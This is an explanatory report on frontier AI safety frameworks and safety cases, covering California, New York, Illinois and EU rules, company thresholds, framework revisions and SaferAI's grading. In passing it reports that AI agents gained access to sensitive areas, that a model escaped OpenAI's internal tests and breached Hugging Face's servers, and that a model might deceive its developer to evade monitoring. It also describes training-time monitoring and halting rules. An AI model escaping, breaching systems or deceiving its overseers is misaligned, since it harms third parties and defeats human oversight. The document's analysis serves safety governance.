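OpenAI wants to apply the idea of safety cases earlier, while a model is still in training. Its guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, call for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft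 or nuclear plants.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the documentation should cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. Another staff member then looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The reviewers include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. The company should also have a plan to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the argument.

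The guidelines also contain an unusually testable halting condition. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically. An auditor could check the logs to see whether training continued past that limit, provided the company had defined the limit and "high-priority" in advance. Careless staff could still acknowledge an alert and do nothing about it.

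On the same day, OpenAI announced a pause in training its newest models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). It cited a growing number of reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. Incidents led to this pause, whereas most halting conditions in the frameworks depend on a model's capabilities, so a framework that lists only capability thresholds would omit this reason for stopping.

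### A shared form of argument

Safety cases could make different safeguards comparable in a way that shared labels can't. One company might offer its model to everybody and block dangerous requests, while another might answer those requests but only for verified laboratories. These safeguards share no name, but both companies could argue for the same claim about how many more people would succeed in making a weapon. Readers could then compare the evidence and the remaining risk.

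This works only if the companies argue for the same claim. Anthropic's recommended claim is that users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, while Google's is that the risk is at an acceptable level. Each company could write a well-structured argument and prove something different. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

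Safety engineers' methods may also fit AI poorly. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system and specify its operating conditions. They usually focus on harm from intended use. Frontier models have very few fixed conditions of use, and much of a safety framework concerns deliberate misuse. The boundary is also hard to draw. If a safety case for OpenAI's internal tests had treated the isolated test environment as the whole system, it would have left out Hugging Face's servers.

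A common template would still help with the competitor clauses. If it required each company to list rivals' weaker safeguards as a separate assumption, a reader could remove that assumption and check whether the rest of the argument still supported releasing the model.

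## Publishing the framework and meeting the law's definitions

As of December 2026, California and the European Union legally require large AI developers to maintain a safety framework, and New York and Illinois will soon add their own requirements. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

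The governor of Illinois signed a third state law on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies have another year to prepare for the framework and audit duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

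The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could start enforcing those rules a year later, under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The AI Act gives few details, so companies can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* instead of working out their own way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the code's safety chapter. Companies that don't sign the code have to show that they comply by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

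The table compares the main duties. The state columns follow the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, for companies that sign the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies | now | from January 2027 | from January 2028 | now |
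| Models covered | over 10²⁶ training operations | same | same | over 10²⁵ training operations |
| Who needs a framework | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | same | same | every provider of a covered model |
| What the public sees | the framework, with redactions | same | same, plus a redacted audit report | a summary, where necessary |
| Other filings | summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | same, plus an ownership statement every two years | same, plus a yearly ownership statement | full framework and model reports, to the EU's AI Office |
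| Framework review | yearly | yearly | yearly | yearly, or sooner if problems arise |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act, because the Code has no penalties of its own. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

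The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the states', so a developer that uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model has duties in the EU but none under the state laws, however dangerous the model is. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold if it is equally capable, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers over the states' computing threshold but below the revenue threshold don't need a framework, but they still have to publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents.

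### What companies publish and what they withhold

California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, protection of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same topics. The state's new AI office, which can write rules to implement the act, will probably determine how much more companies must do to comply with this wording.

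In all three states, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore use a weaker threshold for almost a month before outsiders hear of it.

Companies can redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The invented company could remove the name of its stand-in organism on public safety grounds. Removing the success rate that triggers stronger safeguards would be harder to justify, since an attacker would learn nothing from that number.

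Under the EU's Code, companies disclose much more to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, than to the public. They send the office an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They send a model report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report. For their most capable models, they normally update the model report at least every six months. They publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

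These model reports contain much of the detail that public ones lack. They describe how the company elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers, and they include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. AI Office staff may therefore be able to compare two companies' tests in ways outside researchers cannot.

State transparency reports need only include summaries of the risk assessments and their results. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. This will help researchers collect them, but it won't make companies' tests more alike.

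### Company terms and their legal counterparts

The three states share their main definitions almost word for word, but both the states and the EU use different terms from the companies.

| Company term | State laws | EU Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | frontier AI framework | Safety and Security Framework | The Code also requires forecasts of when the company will reach a higher risk tier. |
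| Model report, system card | transparency report | Safety and Security Model Report | The state report is public, while the Code's goes to the AI Office. |
| Risk domain | the three kinds of incident in "catastrophic risk" | systemic risk | Only the Code covers manipulation. |
| Threat model | no term | systemic risk scenario | The states do not ask for one. |
| Capability threshold | threshold for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | systemic risk tier | The Code's tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's level. |
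| Acceptable deployment threshold | no term | systemic risk acceptance criteria | The states require only a description of how the company reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use. |
| Security level | cybersecurity practices | Security Goal | The Code requires the company to name the attackers it defends against, including insiders. |
| Halting condition | no term | decision not to proceed | The states do not require one. |
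| Deployment | making a model available to a third party | making available on the market | Some companies also use the word for internal use. |

METR (2025) has published a template framework that draws mainly on the Code and also on the common elements of company policies. A later version marks which passages derive from which part of the Code. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code.

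The same term can cover different events in different documents. "Catastrophic risk" in the state laws includes cyberattacks only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the earlier example of the city's water supply, a small criminal group uses a model to write an exploit and then carries out the attack itself. Companies' cyber categories largely cover this kind of help, but the attack would probably not meet the states' definition, because people directed it. For weapons, expert-level help to a human attacker is enough to meet the definition.

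The laws also contain baselines. The states exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company can't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. This is close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This baseline moves as open-weight models improve, so the exemption will cover more capable models over time.

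### One company threshold under the Code

Measure 4.1 of the Code sets out how a company should decide whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons meets some of the measure's conditions. A model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known threat.

The measure requires risk tiers based on what a model can do, and High clearly qualifies. The tiers must also be measurable, which is doubtful for High because "meaningful" is vague. The wording suggested earlier, which states a success rate and baseline, would meet this condition much more clearly.

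The Code also requires at least one tier above the model's current level. OpenAI has a Critical level above High, so it meets this condition for any model that is not yet Critical in biology. But OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, and its Preparedness Framework has no higher level. To meet the condition for that model, OpenAI would need to add one, either in the framework or in its separate governance document.

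Besides defining the tiers, the company has to explain how it uses them to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and why this method keeps both acceptable. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk would need a lot of explanation, since it sets no maximum.

The company then has to add a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. In the earlier calculation, safeguards that turned away 90% of people seeking dangerous help left 40 added successes per 1,000 graduates. If the invented company accepts up to 50, its margin is ten. Safeguards that turned away only 85% would leave 60 added successes and exceed the limit, so the margin is too small unless the company can measure the share turned away to within a few percentage points.

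Companies must also define tiers for the four risks that the Code singles out, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance document has no tiers for manipulation. On a literal reading, this falls short of Measure 4.1, although the AI Office might accept OpenAI's argument that monitoring works better than testing for this risk. According to the European Commission, the Code's signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to ensure the Code is applied coherently. The taskforce could help settle what "measurable" means.

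The company may not develop, release or use the model until the risk is acceptable. This rule is broader than many halting conditions in the companies' own frameworks. But each company writes its own acceptance criteria, so two signatories could both follow the Code and stop at different points.

### Which incidents companies must report

The states require companies to report a "critical safety incident". The phrase has nothing to do with OpenAI's Critical tier. It covers four kinds of event:

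- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

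The Code's list of "serious incidents" is wider. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches, serious damage to property or the environment, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

A hypothetical theft shows how much this matters. On 1 March 2027, a company discovers that thieves have copied the weights of a frontier model it sells in Europe and all three states. Nobody has been hurt at that point. On 11 March, the company learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's network and that a patient died as a result. The attack is over by then.

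| Law | Report on the theft | Report on the death |
|---|---|---|
| California | none | by 26 March (15 days) |
| New York | none | by 14 March (72 hours) |
| Illinois | none | by 14 March (72 hours) |
| EU Code | by 6 March (5 days) | by 21 March (10 days) |

For ten days, the company would have to report the theft to the AI Office but not to any of the three state agencies. After the death, it would have to notify New York and Illinois first. The EU deadline would shorten to two days, or 13 March, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If the thieves were still attacking hospitals, all three states would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

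SB 53 contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. Under the reporting rules, a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Under the whistleblower rules, which protect employees whose job is to assess or manage such incidents, a theft that leads to property damage also counts. An engineer who works on the risk of thefts that cause only property damage could therefore have legal protection for raising concerns about them, even though the company has no duty to report such a theft.

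The breach of Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal tests would also be hard to classify under California law. If nobody was hurt, it would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI, rather than just broken through its controls, and had materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could also dispute whether OpenAI designed the tests to provoke such behaviour. The breach fits much more easily into the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

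### Penalties for breaking one's own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. Promises that were once voluntary are now enforceable, but the law sets no common minimum for them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

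Suppose one company promises to run a laboratory trial before every major release and hold back any model that doubles the graduates' success rate. A rival writes that it "may" run such trials where appropriate. Both skip the trial and release equally dangerous models. California can fine the first company for breaking its framework, but it probably can't fine the second on that ground. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

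The first company could also legally change its threshold from doubling to tripling, as long as it published the new wording and a justification in time.

The law limits this kind of evasion. A framework has to address all ten topics, so a company can't leave out thresholds. Companies also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, so the rival could not claim to have run trials that never happened. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

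The Illinois audits will make it harder for companies to break a promise unnoticed. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted material. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It must report on whether the company substantially complied with the law and on the company's internal controls. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check companies against their own standards. An auditor could report that the first company skipped its trial but would have no common standard for judging whether doubling was the right threshold.

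Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national compliance standard. That is a fair description of the paperwork, since one framework could satisfy most of what all three require, but each company still chooses its own level of safety. The Code comes closer to a common minimum because it requires measurable tiers, a safety margin and acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide.

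### How detailed a framework should be

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a general dilemma behind such choices: governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but those that wait may leave the public unprotected from serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, so it relies on public bodies to verify the companies' claims.

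Detailed commitments are easier to verify. Almost any test will satisfy a commitment only to "test for biological risks", but if the framework specifies forty graduates, a stand-in organism and a doubling of the success rate, an official can check the laboratory records against it.

But detailed promises can go out of date, as Anthropic found with the placeholder tasks in its first policy. Details can also help attackers, especially details about safeguards. And under SB 53, the state can fine a company for breaking any specific promise it makes, so the companies that explain the most take on the most legal risk.

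Companies could avoid much of this by splitting the detail between two documents. The framework would define each threshold in the specific terms suggested earlier, which should stay valid when the tests change. The test procedure would go in the model report, which the company writes for each model. New York's requirement to describe thresholds "in detail" could support this split if the state's AI office interprets it that way.

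More detail will achieve little if nobody can check it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also call on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Federal law could change these duties. SB 53 does not apply where a federal law overrides it. For incident reporting, California and New York can let companies follow federal rules instead of their own if the federal rules are at least equivalent. Illinois will accept federal rules only if they also require independent audits.

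## Comparing frameworks with one another and with earlier versions

A comparison of two frameworks, or of two editions of the same one, is more reliable if the reader takes it in this order:

1. Fix the versions, by number and date.
2. Align the risk domains, so that biology is set against biology.
3. Translate the terms, going by definitions instead of labels.
4. Separate commitments from intentions.
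5. Check what the company did against what it wrote.

A comparison first needs to identify the version of each framework, because companies can revise them while a study is under way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but Anthropic replaced that version before they had finished writing. xAI and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks during the study. METR's *Published company policies* lists each version of Anthropic's policy by month. A company can also have two current frameworks. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which the graders left out because they found the main policy more comprehensive. Someone comparing legal compliance would need the Frontier Compliance Framework.

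### Three errors in translation

The same word can have different meanings in different frameworks. Google calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", while OpenAI reserves "Critical" for its upper tier. Google's first level for weapons concerns people with low to medium resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High. A reader who knows only OpenAI's scale would be far too alarmed by news that a Google model had reached a critical level. The term "third-party review" can also be misread. Anthropic commissions one about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without asking whether the risks in them were acceptable.

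Readers can also miss that two terms mean the same thing. In April 2025 OpenAI renamed its Preparedness Scorecard the Capabilities Report. A reader who searched the new framework for "scorecard" might conclude that OpenAI had stopped reporting whether its models cross thresholds. Anthropic already had a "Capability Report" for much the same purpose. Its newer Risk Reports are broader than OpenAI's Capabilities Reports, because they also cover threat models and safeguards for all of Anthropic's public models.

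Readers can also assume without evidence that a company follows a practice its framework doesn't mention. Stelling and colleagues gave seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, a score of zero for internal audit because they found nothing about it in the companies' frameworks. The frameworks therefore don't show whether these companies audit their risk management, though the companies' size might lead readers to assume they do.

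When a framework omits a risk domain without explanation, the omission is hard to interpret. Cohere says it leaves out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considers the research on them immature. Microsoft leaves out manipulation with little or no explanation, so readers can't tell whether it has similar doubts about the research or handles the problem elsewhere. A comparison table should therefore have separate entries for "rejects" and "not stated".

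### Promises, intentions and conduct

Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores for "we may consider" than for "we will". The distinction matters most when a company changes from one to the other. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in its August version it wrote "we may notify". Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that it "will" update safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

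Intentions are still worth recording if readers can later check whether they were carried out. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards.

A developer may fail to keep even a firm commitment. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI released the model in July 2025 and published the final framework, without those thresholds, in August. The order of events doesn't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but a reader who had only the final framework wouldn't know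 that they had been removed.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed several lapses. It completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The elicitation gap seems the most serious of the three because it can cause tests to miss a dangerous ability, which a three-day delay is unlikely to do. A company that publishes its lapses will also look worse in a comparison than one that never checks for them.

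### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0% (the company doesn't mention it) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally towards the overall score. Within each dimension, the graders gave more weight to criteria they considered more important.

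| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
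| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The six companies whose frameworks contain all nine of METR's elements range from 18% to 34%, so a framework can contain every element and still be quite vague.

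Some criteria had low scores across nearly all companies. Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk before release, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company scored above 10% for a numerical safeguard threshold, such as a maximum rate at which attackers may get past the protections. The median for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

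Every company also scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. OpenAI's score of 16% shows how the arithmetic works. The weights below are an inference from the published scores. Defining the tolerance counts for 80% and having a process for setting it counts for 20%:

- OpenAI describes in words the harm it wants to prevent, which earns 50%. It gives numbers for severe harm but no probability, which earns 10%. If a third part earns nothing and the three count equally, the average is 20%.
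- OpenAI documents no process for setting the tolerance, which earns 0%.
- The total is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%.

The same sum gives 13% for xAI and 23% for Meta. Their published scores are 13% and 22%, so the weights are probably right. Under these weights, OpenAI could raise its score from 16% to 36%, well above Meta's, by documenting an exemplary process without making the tolerance itself any clearer.

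### What a low score shows

The graders chose a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. It comes from an earlier paper that Siméon Campos, one of the graders, wrote with others. The median overall score of 18% therefore means that a company's text contains little of what these graders would expect from a mature, high-risk industry, not that the company does 18% of what safety requires. AI developers have had a few years to write such texts, compared with decades in aviation.

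The bottom row of the table is more informative, because it compares companies with their peers. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance. Companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks, so low governance scores look like a choice. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods to copy.

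This ceiling still depends on the graders' criteria, and it may be too high. Sixteen of the 65 best scores come from companies outside the five that the graders consider the frontier. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a great deal, since it may never have to act on the promise.

Small differences in rank mean very little. Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind by less than one point, and three more points for Google on governance alone would make them equal. On many criteria, the next score up from 25% is 50%, and the graders accept that reasonable people could disagree about which applies. They had two colleagues review every score and published their reasons, so readers can redo a judgement they dispute. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The graders disclose this, but a sceptical reader might want someone else to score that framework.

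Other rankings reverse the order. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also rates Google DeepMind higher. The edition of the index that Stelling and colleagues cite has 33 indicators in six domains and covers much more than frameworks. Meta did well in their study because its framework contains specific threat scenarios and detailed monitoring plans. Google does better in ratings that also count published safety research and model reports. A customer choosing between the two companies would probably care more about these broader ratings, while a regulator who has to enforce the text of a framework would care more about the rating of frameworks alone.

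These framework scores don't measure whether the promises are good. A company can get full credit for stating a threshold that is much too high, and a company with strong private practices but a short document will score badly.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has the longest public record of revisions. It published four versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and May 2025, then five in less than five months of 2026.

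| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | first policy | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests come every six months instead of three, or sooner after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. An early ability to copy itself and survive independently leads to more tests of a model, not automatically to stronger safeguards. | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing, and the ability at that level did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. |
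| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The threshold for AI research splits into two. Anthropic stops promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance. | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups that match the levels. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. | Theft by the few employees capable of it adds little to the risk. |
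| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap. | One company cannot keep the overall risk low by itself. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" AI progress gets a clearer definition. Anthropic states that it may pause even when the policy does not require it. | Readers had found both points unclear. |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. | none in the changelog |
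| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons changes. | The new wording fits the threat better. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The threshold for automated research changes again. Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, no longer with all staff who have regular clearance. | The threshold was hard to apply, and some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. |

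A redline, a copy that marks every added and deleted word, makes small changes easy to find. Version 2.2 changed only one footnote, about insiders, and few readers would have spotted the change by reading two long documents side by side. But in May 2026, Anthropic's website offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 and none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, so the largest revisions were the hardest to trace.

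The cyber category shows the problem. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks, and the changelog doesn't mention cyber at all. Its entry for version 3.0 only calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation. Anthropic's general reason for keeping the policy short is to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. That is reasonable, but cyber is an odd category to drop in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during tests. The policy's category for misaligned systems might cover a model that does this unprompted, but only if its sabotage could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and it would not cover a criminal who uses the model to break into a bank.

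When a company fully rewrites its framework, a table showing whether it kept, changed, moved or dropped each old commitment would be much more useful than a redline, which would mark almost every line.

### How a new definition breaks a series

Even a perfect redline marks only the words that changed, so the reader still has to work out the effect of the changes. Suppose a model can do everything a junior AI researcher does but can't replace senior staff, and AI progress continues at its usual pace.

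| Version | Threshold for AI research | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | the lower of two: fully automates entry-level AI research | over |
| 3.4 | replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | below |

A chart of the number of models over the threshold would show a fall between the two versions, even though no model had become weaker. Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, used the old, lower threshold. If a newer model were later found to be below the version 3.4 threshold, a reader could not conclude from the two findings that little had changed, because they use different thresholds.

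Statisticians deal with this problem by calculating both the old and new measures for a while. A company could do the same by judging its next few models under both definitions. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, which would partly restore what the old, lower threshold provided.

Some definitions become vaguer in later versions. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially accelerated AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell who makes the decision.

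Stelling and colleagues complain that xAI and Google gave no clear justification for such changes. They treat Anthropic's version 3.0 differently. That version removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, which GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traces back to the first policy. But Anthropic published its reasoning at length, which lets critics challenge its argument that a lone pause would leave the most careless developers in front. The explanation doesn't make the new promise any stronger, so a comparison should record both the weaker commitment and the better explanation.

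### OpenAI's rewrites

OpenAI made the first major revision to its framework in April 2025, reducing the risk levels to two, High and Critical, and removing persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in its headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The headline goes further than that, since moving a risk elsewhere isn't the same as dismissing it. But after the move, a finding about persuasion could no longer trigger the framework's safeguards, and readers lost the series of persuasion results from one model to the next.

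OpenAI also dropped the "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk, which its 2023 version had promised. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. A single overall grade would hide that the revision improved some parts and weakened others.

OpenAI began a second rewrite of its framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Most of the existing framework dated from 2023, according to Axios, and models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company needed a broader approach that covered training as well as deployment.

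OpenAI changed its safety practice before it changed the text of its framework. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The April 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and Astra was the first of those. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

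These numbers are much easier to check than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. But on 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework that would formally set out its new practices. A reader who compared only published frameworks would have underestimated OpenAI's precautions that autumn. California also probably can't fine the company for abandoning a practice that appears only in a blog post.

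Readers can still check OpenAI's conduct with Astra against the published text, because it contains the rule described earlier on halting development of a Critical model.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical. |
| 18 August | It had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements. |
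| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. |

This is consistent with the framework, and OpenAI acted before it was certain about the rating. The record has two weaknesses as evidence that the threshold works. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, so it might have paused even without the threshold. OpenAI also decided for itself what a Critical standard required and whether it had met that standard.

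The breach also exposed a limit of rules that depend on capability, since they call for weaker precautions when a company underestimates its model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports, from a briefing by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Some changes don't show up in a comparison of a framework's versions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks without changing the framework's text.

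## Deriving one minimum threshold from several companies' wording

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues try to turn the differently worded thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into a common minimum that an auditor could check. They argue that without one, a company can claim commitments similar to its rivals' while acting on weaker ones, and the rivals then feel pressure to follow. They propose a pass-or-fail test for cyberattacks and a limit on the pace of progress for AI research, but they find that the evidence doesn't yet support a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

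### The cyber wording

| Company and level | What the model has to do or cause | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | none stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | none stated |
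| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | no generative AI |
| Anthropic | no threshold | none |

Anthropic's main policy never had a finished cyber threshold. Version 2.2 named cyber operations as a possible danger but described the exact threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present", and version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has risk tiers for cyber offence but does not explicitly tie them to thresholds. The last row is therefore true only of the main policy.

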